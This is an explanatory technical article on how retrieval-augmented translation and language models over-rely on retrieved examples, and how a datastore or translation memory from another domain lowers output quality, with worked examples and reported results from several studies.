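# Why retrieval-augmented models over-rely on retrieved examples and fail when the examples come from another domain

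## How a model uses retrieved examples, and what a domain mismatch is

A retrieval-augmented model looks up items in an external collection when it is used and conditions its output on them. A translation system may look up earlier translations of similar sentences, and a question-answering system may look up paragraphs from an encyclopedia. Retrieval is appealing largely because a collection is easier to change than a model. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adjusting them again takes time and computing power, while anyone can add text to a collection or replace it. One of the main arguments for retrieval in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is that an operator can move a model to a new subject by changing the collection, without further training.

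If the collection comes from a different subject area than the input, the examples the model retrieves may not fit, and the model may follow them anyway. Its output can then be worse than it would have been without retrieval.

### From the input to the retrieved items

In an invented example, a company wants to translate an English software manual into German. The manual includes the sentence "Restart the tablet after the update", for which a good translation is "Starten Sie das Tablet nach dem Update neu". The company has no translated manuals, but it has a large stock of medicine package leaflets, with each English sentence stored beside its German translation, and it connects these to the translation system. One of the stored pairs is "Swallow the tablet after the meal" and "Schlucken Sie die Tablette nach der Mahlzeit". English uses "tablet" for both the computer and the pill, while German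 uses *Tablet* for the computer and *Tablette* for the pill.

The stock of sentence pairs is called the datastore. Before the system goes into use, engineers build an index that makes the datastore fast to search. For each input, a component called the retriever selects items from the datastore, and another called the generator produces the output from the input and those items.

Many retrievers score items by the words they share with the input. The usual formula is BM25. In the version that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, use, the score of a stored item $d$ for a query $q$ simplifies to a sum over the words of the query, numbered by $i$:

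$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{f_i}{f_i+k_1\,[1+b\,(r-1)]},\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{N+1}{n_i+0.5}$$

$N$ is the number of items in the datastore, $n_i$ is the number of items that contain the word, and $f_i$ is the number of times the word occurs in $d$. The first factor, $w_i$, gives rare words a high weight and common words almost none. The second factor grows with each repetition of the word, but by less each time. It also corrects for the item's length through $r$, which is that length divided by the average item length. The designer sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$.

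Suppose the company has 10,000 leaflet sentences, of which 9,000 contain "the" and 2,000 contain "tablet". The first factor is then about 0.1 for "the" and 1.6 for "tablet". No leaflet contains "update", so its weight would be 9.9, the highest possible in this datastore. But $f_i$ is zero for "update" in every item, so it adds nothing to any score. If "restart" is missing from the leaflets too, the ranking depends on "the", "tablet" and "after", which don't help distinguish software from medicine.

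The other common method compares meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text as a point in a space. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses lists of 768 numbers. Its system encodes the whole datastore in advance, encodes the question when it arrives, and retrieves the texts whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the question's embedding. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. During training, the encoders learn to give a question a larger dot product with a passage that answers it than with other passages. The method can match a question about a "bad guy" to a text about a "villain", where a word-based retriever would find no overlap. With a good encoder, it might also place a text about restarting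 a computer far from one about swallowing a pill.

That would not keep the leaflets out, because both kinds of retriever rank the datastore by score and return the best $k$ items, where $k$ is a number the designer has fixed. If $k$ is four, the company's system returns four leaflet sentences, however low they score, and even the top-ranked one may still be a poor match. Plain top-$k$ retrieval has no minimum score, but designers can add one, below which the retriever returns nothing. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds that adapt to the query.

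### Three ways into the generator

Retrieved items can enter the generator at its input, in its inner layers or at its output. The simplest method adds them to the input as text. The system places the leaflet sentence and its translation before "Restart the tablet after the update", and the generator reads all of it as one sequence. This method needs no change to the generator's design, and it is usually the only one available with commercial models. As *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) points out, an operator who can only send text to a model and receive text back has no access to its inner layers or output probabilities. However, each retrieved item takes up room in the input and increases the computation needed to process it.

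A generator can also read retrieved items through separate attention layers. In attention, a neural network computes how much each piece of text should count at a given step and combines the pieces using those weights. In this design, one part of the network encodes the leaflet sentences separately, and added layers let the generator use them while it works on the software sentence. Asai and colleagues give the example of RETRO, a language model that can take in many stored chunks of text, all encoded beforehand without reference to the query. This design is harder to add to an existing model because the added layers need training.

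The third route uses the retrieved items only at the last step. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The system computes a second set of probabilities from the retrieved items and takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose *Tablet* has a probability of 70 percent from the generator, and *Tablette* has 90 percent from the leaflets. With equal weights, *Tablette* has the higher average, although the generator alone would have chosen the right word. These systems usually store an entry for every token in the collection, along with the text before it, so they need a much larger index.

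The routes differ in how a bad item can be kept from affecting the output. With a weighted average, the weight controls how much the retrieved items count, and a designer can set it by hand. With added text or attention layers, the generator must learn what to ignore. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation* (2022) calls this learning implicit, because training rewards good outputs without marking the harmful parts of the retrieved examples. In *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this filtering denoising and treat it as one of the generator's two tasks, alongside reasoning. A generator trained only with items that fit well has had little chance to learn it.

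### Examples and passages

The leaflet pair is a retrieved example, meaning a stored input and its output. It shows the generator how someone handled a similar case. Other retrieved examples pair a question with the database query that answers it, or a past task with the actions that completed it. A retrieved passage is text without this input-output structure, such as a page on how tablets install updates. The generator is meant to use it as evidence for a fact.

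An unfitting passage can supply a wrong or distracting fact, while an unfitting example supplies a ready-made output whose words or labels the generator can copy whether or not they suit the input. For example, a generator translating an instruction to restart a tablet computer could copy "Tablette", the German word for a pill, and produce the fluent but wrong sentence "Starten Sie die Tablette nach dem Update neu".

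### Where the fault lies

Such a sentence can have several causes. The datastore might contain a pair from a software manual that the retriever ranked too low to return, or it might contain nothing suitable. The retriever might also return a suitable pair, or a mix of good and bad ones, that the generator uses badly. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) distinguishes the same three causes for question answering, under the names of missed top-ranked documents, missing content and answers not extracted.

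Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording more than the final output. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separately counts how often any retrieved text came from the right source, how often the answer reached the generator's input, and how often the generator then gave that answer. A failure points to retrieval if no retrieved text came from the right source, and to the generator if the right source was retrieved and the answer reached the input but the output was still wrong.

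In a domain mismatch, the datastore contains no useful examples, and the ones retrieved mislead the generator. The company's retriever worked correctly, since no better pair exists, and a stronger retriever would only rank the leaflets more accurately. The result therefore depends on how the generator handles the retrieved pairs. A question-answering system can reply that it does not know, but a translation system has to produce a translation, and it does best to translate without using them.

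### What makes two domains differ

A domain is a subject area, source or family of tasks with its own vocabulary and patterns, such as medicine, law or software manuals. Retrieval is matched when the datastore comes from the same domain as the input, and mismatched when it comes from other domains.

The terms for this mismatch come from work on distribution shift, where a model meets data unlike its training data. In their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds, two of which apply to the leaflets. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same. For example, the manuals are about updates and the leaflets are about meals. The leaflets are then mostly useless, because they contain no translation of "update". In concept shift, the right output for the same input changes, as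 it does for "tablet". This makes the leaflets dangerous, because their translation of "tablet" is wrong for the manual.

The usual definition of domain mismatch compares training data with test data, but a retrieval-augmented model also has a datastore. The generator may have been trained on thousands of software manuals and be able to translate the sentence well without retrieval. In that case, only the datastore comes from another domain.

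### Two sources of knowledge, and over-reliance on one

The generator can therefore take its translation of "tablet" from two places. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) distinguish in-weights learning from in-context learning. In-weights learning uses information stored in the model's weights during training, which is where *Tablet* would come from. In-context learning uses information that appears only in the input at the time of use, without changing the weights, and *Tablette* would come from there.

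In-context learning can work in at least two ways. A model may compare the new case with the examples along every feature and copy the output of the most similar one, which the paper calls exemplar-based generalization. Or it may find a sparse rule behind the examples and apply that. The difference matters because a mismatched example can suggest the wrong word and still illustrate a useful rule. As an exemplar, the leaflet pair suggests the wrong noun, *Tablette*, but it also shows that German instructions address the reader with the polite "Sie", which holds for software manuals too.

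*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the competition explicit in a simplified model. One predictor uses only the query, another uses only the labels in the context, and a gate decides how much weight each predictor gets for each input. If every label in the context is *Tablette*, the context predictor can only predict *Tablette*, so the model can correctly give a different answer only if the gate puts enough weight on the query predictor.

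Over-reliance means following retrieved items when ignoring them would give a better output. To detect it, researchers compare the model's score with a no-retrieval baseline, which is the score of a comparable model that receives no retrieved items. The gain from retrieval is the score with matched retrieval minus this baseline. The harm is the baseline minus the score with mismatched retrieval. Say the company's system scores 40 without retrieval and would score 46 with translated manuals, a gain of 6. If it scores 43 with the leaflets, they help less than manuals would but do no harm. If it scores 35 with them, the harm is 5.

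A drop from matched to mismatched retrieval therefore doesn't prove over-reliance, because some of the gain must disappear when the good examples do. To show over-reliance, the score has to fall below the baseline. Even then, the score is an average over many sentences, and the measured harm can be zero when the leaflets ruined some sentences but improved others. Copying doesn't prove over-reliance either, because copying *Tablet* would be correct if the datastore contained a software manual.

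A generator can also rely too little on retrieved examples. Leung and colleagues list "parametric overreliance" among their error types, meaning that the model answers from its weights when it should follow the retrieved documents. If the company's own manuals always translate "tablet" as *Gerät* (device) but the generator writes *Tablet*, it has ignored a good example. A model that ignored its datastore entirely would avoid any harm from retrieved examples but would also gain nothing from retrieval.

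### The scores

BLEU, the standard score for machine translation, runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many sequences of one to four words the output shares with a human reference translation, and penalizes outputs that are too short. The sentence about rebooting a pill shares six of its eight words with the correct translation, but its BLEU score is only about 41 because the two wrong words also break up most of the longer sequences. CIDEr scores an image caption by the word sequences it shares with several captions people wrote for the same picture. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection of captions, so stock phrases such as "a picture of" add little to the score.

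Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. In question answering, it is often measured by exact match, which requires an answer to match the reference word for word, ignoring small differences in spelling and punctuation. F1 instead gives partial credit for shared words. Success rate is the share of tasks completed by an agent, a model that acts in several steps.

Loss measures a language model's predictions directly. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is *Tablet* and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. If the leaflets lower that probability to one twentieth, the loss rises to 3.0. Lower loss is better, so an increase means the predictions got worse.

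## Machine translation with a translation memory from another field

Professional translators often work with a translation memory, a store of sentences that people have already translated. When a new sentence comes in, the software searches the memory for similar ones and offers their translations as suggestions. A stored sentence that is similar but not identical to the new one is called a fuzzy match. In *Rethinking Translation Memory Augmented Neural Machine Translation*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2023) measure similarity by counting the changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence and subtracting the result from 1. If the new sentence is "Restart the tablet after the update", the stored sentence "Swallow the tablet after the meal", from a medicine leaflet, differs in two of six words and scores 0.67, even though it comes from the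 wrong field.

Translators don't always have a translation memory from the right field. Hoang, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Retrieval Augmented Translation via Shuffling of Suggestions*, give the example of a translator who has a patent to translate but no patent memory, and who loads a memory of software texts as the nearest substitute. They tested how a poorly matched memory affects a machine translation system that takes the memory's suggestions as input.

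### Twelve domains with matched and mismatched memories

The system is a Transformer, the standard neural network design for translation. Its input is the English sentence followed by $k$ suggestions, where $k$ ranges from 1 to 5. BM25 picks the suggestions by comparing the new sentence with the English side of the memory, but the Transformer receives only the translations. In the leaflet example, it would receive "Schlucken Sie die Tablette nach der Mahlzeit" without the English original, and would have to infer which German words correspond to which English ones.

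The test covered five domains for English-German and seven for English-French. In the mismatched condition, suggestions came from a pool of every domain except the test sentence's own. The retriever could therefore still choose the closest sentence from four other domains for English-German or six for English-French, which makes this a milder test than using a translation memory from a single wrong domain.

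Averaged over domains and values of $k$, the English-German system scored 37.61 BLEU without retrieval, 41.34 with matched suggestions and 32.89 with mismatched ones. Matched suggestions thus raised the score by 3.73 points, and mismatched ones lowered it by 4.72. The English-French scores were 55.86, 56.59 and 44.39, a gain of 0.73 and a loss of 11.47. Increasing the number of mismatched suggestions from one to five lowered the average further, from 34.22 to 31.76 in German and from 47.93 to 41.57 in French.

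The averages hide large differences between domains. These are the BLEU scores with two suggestions:

| Domain | No retrieval | Matched | Mismatched | Mismatched, after training on sampled matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: software | 39.22 | 41.52 | 41.16 | 40.81 |
| German: law | 53.06 | 57.86 | 44.41 | 49.37 |
| German: religion | 23.03 | 30.67 | 16.48 | 21.01 |
| German: medicine | 48.48 | 53.52 | 41.95 | 46.85 |
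| German: subtitles | 24.24 | 23.83 | 23.84 | 23.92 |
| French: law | 65.58 | 70.25 | 56.89 | 60.20 |
| French: medicine | 57.92 | 60.20 | 51.36 | 52.66 |
| French: software | 48.89 | 50.28 | 42.18 | 45.55 |
| French: news | 34.43 | 33.95 | 33.15 | 34.12 |
| French: banking | 57.32 | 58.65 | 47.42 | 50.36 |
| French: religion | 86.87 | 83.99 | 49.62 | 81.76 |
| French: TED talks | 40.03 | 40.32 | 39.09 | 39.85 |

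Suggestions from another field lowered the score on French religious texts from 86.87 to 49.62, and five such suggestions lowered it to 33.88. The baseline of 86.87 is very high for translation, probably because the test sentences closely resembled the model's training sentences. Even matched suggestions lowered the score. Religious texts account for about half of the average drop in French, which would be about 6.4 points without them instead of 11.5.

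German software texts are the exception, because they improved even with mismatched suggestions, at every value of $k$. With five suggestions, the mismatched memory did slightly better than the matched one (40.83 against 40.58), so software vocabulary in the suggestions can't explain much of the improvement. The suggestions may not be the cause at all, because the baseline is a separate model trained without suggestions, and the two models may differ in how well they translate software texts. The paper doesn't report a run of the retrieval model without suggestions, which would settle this. French software texts lost almost seven points, so the exception doesn't hold for software texts in general.

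### Does training on close matches teach copying?

Hoang and colleagues attribute the harm to training. If the system always trains with the closest matches in the memory, copying from them usually helps, so the system learns to copy matches whether or not they fit. Their remedy changes only the training, replacing the top $k$ matches with $k$ drawn at random from the top ten. Some of these fit badly, so the system has a chance to learn when to ignore them. Other researchers later tried the same sampling on image captions.

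With mismatched suggestions, the retrained system scored 35.28 in German and 49.20 in French, up from 32.89 and 44.39. (The paper puts the French improvement at 5.81 points, but its averages differ by 4.81.) With matched suggestions, it lost 0.15 on average in both languages, but the change depended on $k$. In German, it lost 1.88 points with one suggestion and gained 1.05 with four. This may be because one random draw from ten often misses the best match, whereas four draws usually include some good ones.

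However, when the memory comes from another field, the repaired system is still worse than no retrieval, by 2.3 points in German and 6.7 in French. Most of the French improvement comes from religion, where the average over all values of $k$ rose from 45.2 to 70.3. In the other six French domains, sampling recovered only about 1.4 points on average.

One pattern in the results supports the copying explanation. With three matched suggestions, 36 to 41 percent of the suggested words appeared in the German output for law, medicine and religion. Suggestions were most useful to copy in these domains, and mismatched suggestions lowered their scores by 8 to 9.5 points. For software and subtitles, only 27 and 21 percent of the words in matched suggestions appeared in the output, and mismatched suggestions raised the score in one domain and lowered it by less than a point in the other. A system that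 had learned to copy wherever copying used to help would behave this way.

The evidence that sampling cures the copying is weaker. Hoang and colleagues say that the retrained system is more selective, citing the share of words from mismatched suggestions that appear in its output. But that share fell by only about one percentage point, for example from 17.8 to 17.0 percent in law, while the share from matched suggestions fell by about one and a half points. The system used slightly fewer words from good and bad suggestions alike, which looks more like a general drop in copying than selectivity. The measure is also crude, since it counts words such as "der" and "und" that would appear in almost any German translation, and the paper gives no figure for the model without retrieval. Since even a few wrong words can lower BLEU noticeably, reduced copying may well explain part of the recovery,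 but these figures can't show how much.

The size of the harm also depends on the baseline, which had trained on text from all the test domains. Because it could already translate law and medicine, a fitting memory could improve its output only a little, and a bad one could make it much worse. In a companion paper, *Improving Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation by Controlling Source and Fuzzy-Match Interactions*, Hoang, Sachan and colleagues (2022) study the more usual commercial case, where one general system serves thousands of customers and receives each customer's memory only when it translates. They trained on a public collection of general text and tested on the same kinds of specialist domains. The German baseline then scored only 24.99, and appending three matched suggestions in the same way raised the score to 34.88. In French, the score rose from 34.60 to 46.52.

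Matched retrieval thus raised scores by ten points or more for a system not trained in the field, but by less than four for a system that was. The companion paper didn't test mismatched memories. The same bad suggestions might lower the untrained system's scores less, because its translations without retrieval would already be weaker.

That paper also found a fault in how the system reads several suggestions at once. When they share one input, the attention layers connect each suggestion to the others as well as to the English sentence. A design that removed only the connections between suggestions scored 1.43 points higher on average in German. Interference between suggestions might therefore partly explain why harm grew with $k$ in the mismatched test, though nobody has tried this design there.

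### When a memory from the right field hurts

Hao and colleagues found that a translation memory can reduce translation quality even without a domain mismatch. On German-English texts from European Union law, a memory raised BLEU from 60.83 to 63.76 when the system had all the training data. When they kept only a quarter of the data for training and retrieval, the memory lowered BLEU from 54.54 to 53.92. In a similar low-data test on medicine, law, software, the Koran and subtitles, it lowered average BLEU from 33.51 to 32.02.

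Their explanation uses the distinction between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a type of model can't fit the data well, and variance is the error that comes from sensitivity to the particular data it trained on. To estimate them, they split the training data into parts, trained a model on each and compared the predictions. For a correct next word $y$, the average loss splits into

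$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[-\ln P(y)]}_{\text{average loss}}=\underbrace{-\ln \bar P(y)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P\,\|\,P)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

$P$ is one model's set of probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the models. $\bar P$ is a combined prediction, obtained by averaging the models' log-probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they agree. Suppose the right word is *Tablet*, and two models give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and give the rest to *Tablette*. Their average loss is 0.916. The combined prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693, and the remaining 0.223 is variance.

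Adding a translation memory lowered the model's bias but raised its variance. When the model encoded the sentence and its retrieved matches together, squared bias fell from 1.95 to 1.75 and variance rose from 0.209 to 0.226. When it encoded them separately, squared bias fell from 2.00 to 1.85 and variance rose more steeply, from 0.157 to 0.217. Hao and colleagues conclude that the lower bias outweighs the added variance when data is plentiful, but not when it is scarce.

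The measurements support only part of this explanation. In both designs, the sum of squared bias and variance is still lower with a memory, so these figures don't reproduce the reversal seen in BLEU. The explanation depends on variance growing enough to cause that reversal as the training data shrinks. The paper bases this on general learning theory and doesn't measure variance at several data sizes.

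The paper's remedy is to predict each word several times, using one retrieved match each time, and take a weighted average of the probabilities. A small added network sets the weights. In the low-data test over five domains, this system scored 35.05, above both the ordinary memory system and the model without a memory. Some of that lead may come from extra training, because Hao and colleagues tuned the weighted system on most of the validation data, which researchers normally keep aside for choosing between models. The weighted system also takes twice as long to translate as a standard system.

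Averaging reduces the effect of one bad match, but a memory from another field can make all the matches wrong in the same way. If five leaflet sentences each push the system towards *Tablette*, their average does too. Because the weights add up to 1 across the matches, the network can give one match more weight than another but can't reduce the weight of all of them at once. The variance account therefore explains why a system may react too strongly to whichever matches it happens to get, but not the systematic error from a memory in which "tablet" always means a pill.

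### Language models prompted with translation examples

A large language model can translate without any training on fuzzy matches. The user puts a few sentence pairs in the prompt, followed by the new sentence. Hoang and colleagues' explanation doesn't directly apply here, because such a model wasn't trained specifically to copy from close matches. The examples also show the model what task to do and what format to answer in, and even a badly chosen example can help with that.

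A single bad example can sharply reduce translation quality. In *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prompted XGLM, a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, with one German-English pair. Their best pair gave 32.14 BLEU, and a noisy, unrelated pair gave 1.12. With both pairs in the prompt, the score was 25.54 if the bad one came last and 31.43 if it came first. The paper found that good examples were well-formed pairs whose two sides had the same meaning, so the low score probably reflects the bad pair's poor translation more than its different subject matter.

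Agrawal and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they changed the domain of the examples but kept their quality high. They tested medicine, law, software and the Koran with 16 fixed examples, chosen in advance because they worked well. Average BLEU was 27.61 with examples from the test domain and 24.95 with examples from news. The paper reports no score without examples, so the drop doesn't show that the news examples made translations worse than using none. When 16 examples were retrieved separately for each sentence from its own domain, the average was 45.02. Most of what a user loses with the news examples is therefore the benefit of a translation memory from the right domain.

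Arcan (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, shows that much of the benefit of similar examples can come from having any examples at all. On English-Portuguese, the model Mistral scored 21.73 BLEU without examples, 37.09 with five random ones and 37.91 with five similar ones. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, did worse with examples of either kind, falling from 38.91 to about 37. All the text came from one general-purpose test collection, so the study doesn't test mismatched domains, but it does affect how to interpret studies that do. If a model scores badly without examples because it doesn't answer in the expected form, mismatched examples can raise its score by correcting the form, even if they make its choice of words worse.

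Examples from the right field seem to add largely style. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation*, gave two Google models three retrieved examples per sentence from law, medicine or the Koran. They scored the output with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Gemma 2 gained 3.4 points on average and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro about 1.5. Their analysis found that the examples mainly conveyed the style of the target text and that terminology was less important. Agrawal and colleagues had seen the same imitation on a small scale. After an example with "we're", XGLM wrote "I'm" where the reference had "I am". A model with a mismatched memory may thus translate every term correctly but use the wrong style, such as that of a leaflet for a manual.

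A retriever's similarity scores reveal little about the quality of a translation memory. Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, started with 997 professional translations as examples for English-Swahili and added up to 20,000 pairs of lower quality. The average similarity of the retrieved examples rose because the larger store contained closer matches, but the model's translations got worse. Quality fell most with random selection. It fell least with selection by sentence embeddings, partly because this method picked more of the professional translations than BM25 did. Some systems now filter examples by quality. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a system for 1,600 languages that puts up to 80 retrieved pairs in the prompt and stores quality measures with the pairs so they can be filtered. Such a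 filter can remove bad translations but would not remove good ones from another field.

Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate Wikipedia text from English into seven languages with few speakers online, such as Efik and Ibibio, both from Nigeria. The examples came from either Wikipedia or the Bible. Wikipedia examples kept improving the translations as their number grew towards 1,000. With Bible examples, the scores levelled off or fell, much as Hoang and colleagues' system got worse with each added mismatched suggestion. BM25 selected both kinds of example, so the retrieval method couldn't explain the difference. Some languages still benefited from the Bible examples, Efik and Ibibio more than others. A model that knows little of a language can probably learn words and grammar even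 from the Bible, so it has more to gain from poorly matched examples than a model that could already translate the text well.

The clearest over-reliance in language models appeared in an experiment that used wrong hints rather than wrong examples. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had models translate sentences with idioms and gave them a supposedly retrieved meaning for each idiom. For the Finnish *kankkulan kaivoon*, the correct hint was "down the drain", an irrelevant one was "to Kankkula's house" and an opposite one was "to good use". Another language model then rated from 0 to 3 how faithfully each translation conveyed the idiom.

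For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, average fidelity was 1.6 without a hint, 2.3 with the correct hint, 1.2 with the irrelevant one and 0.8 with the opposite one. The 7-billion-parameter version, which already knew fewer idioms, scored 1.2 both without a hint and with the irrelevant one. Opposite meanings are an artificial test, and few real translation memories would supply them so consistently, but they resemble the *Tablette* case, where the retrieved text gives a wrong meaning for the word in question.

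Step-by-step reasoning didn't protect the models. Qwen3 scored 0.8 on opposite hints without written reasoning and only 0.4 with it. Its reasoning often contradicted the hint, but the translation still followed the hint. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but Sun and colleagues saw similar trends in a supplementary test of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from 2025.

The most effective fix tested was fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on opposite hints paired with correct translations, mixed with sentences that had no hint. Unlike training on sampled matches, this brought the model back to about its no-hint level. On Hindi idioms, fidelity with opposite hints rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the same as without a hint. But the model also relied less on correct hints, and its score with them fell from 2.1 to 1.7.

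## Nearest-neighbour translation with a datastore from the wrong field

Hoang and colleagues attributed the harm from a mismatched translation memory to training, which had taught their system to copy close matches. Nearest-neighbour machine translation, or kNN-MT, involves no such training, because it adds a datastore to an already trained translation model without changing the model's weights. A datastore from the wrong field still lowers its scores, often by 15 to 20 BLEU points, mainly because of how the method combines two sets of probabilities.

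### A lookup at every word

*Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) adapts an earlier method for language models to translation. The resulting method, kNN-MT, searches its datastore for every word it writes, whereas the systems in the previous section retrieve whole sentences once per input.

To build the datastore, engineers run the translation model over each stored sentence pair and save one entry for every word of the translation. The entry's key is the model's hidden state just before that word, a list of numbers computed from the source sentence and the preceding words of the translation. Its value is the word itself. The leaflet sentence "Schlucken Sie die Tablette nach der Mahlzeit" produces seven entries, one of which has the hidden state after "Schlucken Sie" as its key and "die" as its value.

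Suppose the system is translating "Restart the tablet after the update" and has written "Starten Sie". The translation model computes its own probabilities for the next word, $p_{\text{NMT}}$. The retriever takes the model's current hidden state and finds the $k$ stored keys closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used 64. The values of these neighbours give a second set of probabilities:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=y} e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

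Here $d_i$ is the squared distance from the current hidden state to the key of neighbour $i$, and $v_i$ is that neighbour's value. The numerator includes only the neighbours whose value is the word $y$. The designer sets the temperature $T$, and a higher temperature makes the neighbours' weights more equal. The final probability is a weighted average:

$$p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{NMT}}(y)$$

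In the original method, $\lambda$ is a fixed number that the designer tunes on validation sentences. With matched datastores, Khandelwal and colleagues chose 0.4 for news and 0.7 or 0.8 for medicine, law, software, the Koran and subtitles. Their German-English model had trained mainly on news, so in the specialist domains the datastore often gave better predictions than the model. Retrieval raised the average BLEU score over those five domains from 33.82 to 42.63.

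### Why distant neighbours keep their full weight

The denominator makes the neighbours' weights add up to 1, however far away the neighbours are. With $T=10$, two neighbours at distances 10 and 20 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At distances 1,010 and 1,020 they get the same weights, because adding a constant to every distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The formula keeps the differences between the distances but discards their overall size, which would reveal that the datastore contains nothing suitable. A fixed $\lambda$ can't make up for this, because it gives the neighbours the same share of the decision every time.

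In the tablet example, the right next word is "das", which goes with *Tablet*, and the wrong one is "die", which goes with *Tablette*. Say the translation model gives "das" a probability of 0.6 and "die" 0.1, while the leaflet neighbours give them 0.05 and 0.8. With $\lambda=0.7$, the results are:

$$p(\text{das})=0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.6=0.215$$

$$p(\text{die})=0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.59$$

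The wrong word wins easily, and with these probabilities it would win at any $\lambda$ above 0.4.

Neighbours can override even a very confident translation model in this way. If no neighbour has the right word as its value, $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is zero for that word, and its final probability can't exceed $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.8$, even if the translation model gives the right word a probability of 1, its final probability is only 0.2. Any word with more than a quarter of the neighbours' weight then has a higher probability.

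One wrong word can also lead to more. The hidden state depends on the words already written, so after "Starten Sie die" the next search will probably favour leaflet entries with the value *Tablette*. The translation model itself is also likely to give *Tablet* a lower probability, because it would be ungrammatical after "die".

### Swapping the medical and software datastores

In *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a German-English model a datastore from medicine or software and had it translate text from the other field. The model retrieved 32 neighbours per word, and the researchers tuned its settings on the datastore's own domain. A company would face the same mismatch if it set up a system for medicine leaflets and then received a sentence from a software manual.

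On medical text, the software datastore lowered BLEU from 39.99 without retrieval to 25.82. On software text, the medical datastore lowered it from 38.35 to 15.79. This loss of 22.6 points was more than three times the gain from a matched datastore, which raised the software score to 44.81. The paper's text and table caption differ on which domain the test sentences came from. This section follows the caption because the scores without retrieval then match the paper's main results for each domain.

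Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Kernel-Smoothed Machine Translation with Retrieved Examples*, found losses of a similar size on news. They attached five specialist datastores to a general model, one at a time, and averaged the scores. The table gives their results for news and Zheng and colleagues' for medicine and software. The last column shows results when a small trained network sets the weight of retrieval separately for each word.

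| Text | Datastore | No retrieval | Fixed weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, German-English | Software | 39.99 | 25.82 | 37.78 |
| Software, German-English | Medicine | 38.35 | 15.79 | 30.09 |
| News, English-German | One specialist domain | 27.20 | 8.32 | 25.63 |
| News, German-English | One specialist domain | 31.49 | 13.18 | 30.23 |

Fine-tuning the general model on the specialist texts also made it worse at translating news, but less so than retrieval did. The fine-tuned model scored 14.17 into German and 17.82 into English. An operator can undo the damage from retrieval at once by disconnecting the datastore, but undoing fine-tuning requires restoring the old weights.

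### A network that can choose zero neighbours

Meta-k, the network Zheng and colleagues added, addresses a problem that occurs even with a matched datastore. In one of their examples, the right word, "spreadsheet", was among the nearest neighbours, but with 32 neighbours the system wrote "table" because that word was more common among the rest. Using fewer neighbours would have fixed this error but caused others elsewhere, so Meta-k chooses the number of neighbours for each word.

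It does this by spreading its weight over several options:

$$p(y)=w_0\,p_{\text{NMT}}(y)+\sum_{k\in\{1,2,4,8,16,32\}} w_k\,p_{k\text{NN}}(y)$$

The weights add up to 1, and $w_0$ is the weight for using no neighbours, so $1-w_0$ replaces $\lambda$ but can change from word to word. The network's inputs are each neighbour's distance and a running count of the different words among the neighbours' values. If eight neighbours have eight different values, retrieval has probably found nothing useful. The network is tiny and trains on about 2,000 sentences while the translation model stays fixed.

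With mismatched datastores, Meta-k recovered most of the loss but still scored 2.2 points below the baseline on medical text and 8.3 below on software text. Its training may partly explain this, because the training sentences came from the same domain as the datastore and the network learned how far to rely on neighbours that were usually helpful. With matched datastores, Meta-k had raised scores by 16.2 points in medicine and 9.3 in software, so training with the medical datastore would have favoured retrieval more strongly. That datastore also caused the larger loss when it was used on software text. Hoang and colleagues' results had a similar pattern, though two cases are too few to establish it here.

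The network's inputs can also be misleading. If every leaflet neighbour has "die" as its value, the count of different words is one, the same as for perfect retrieval.

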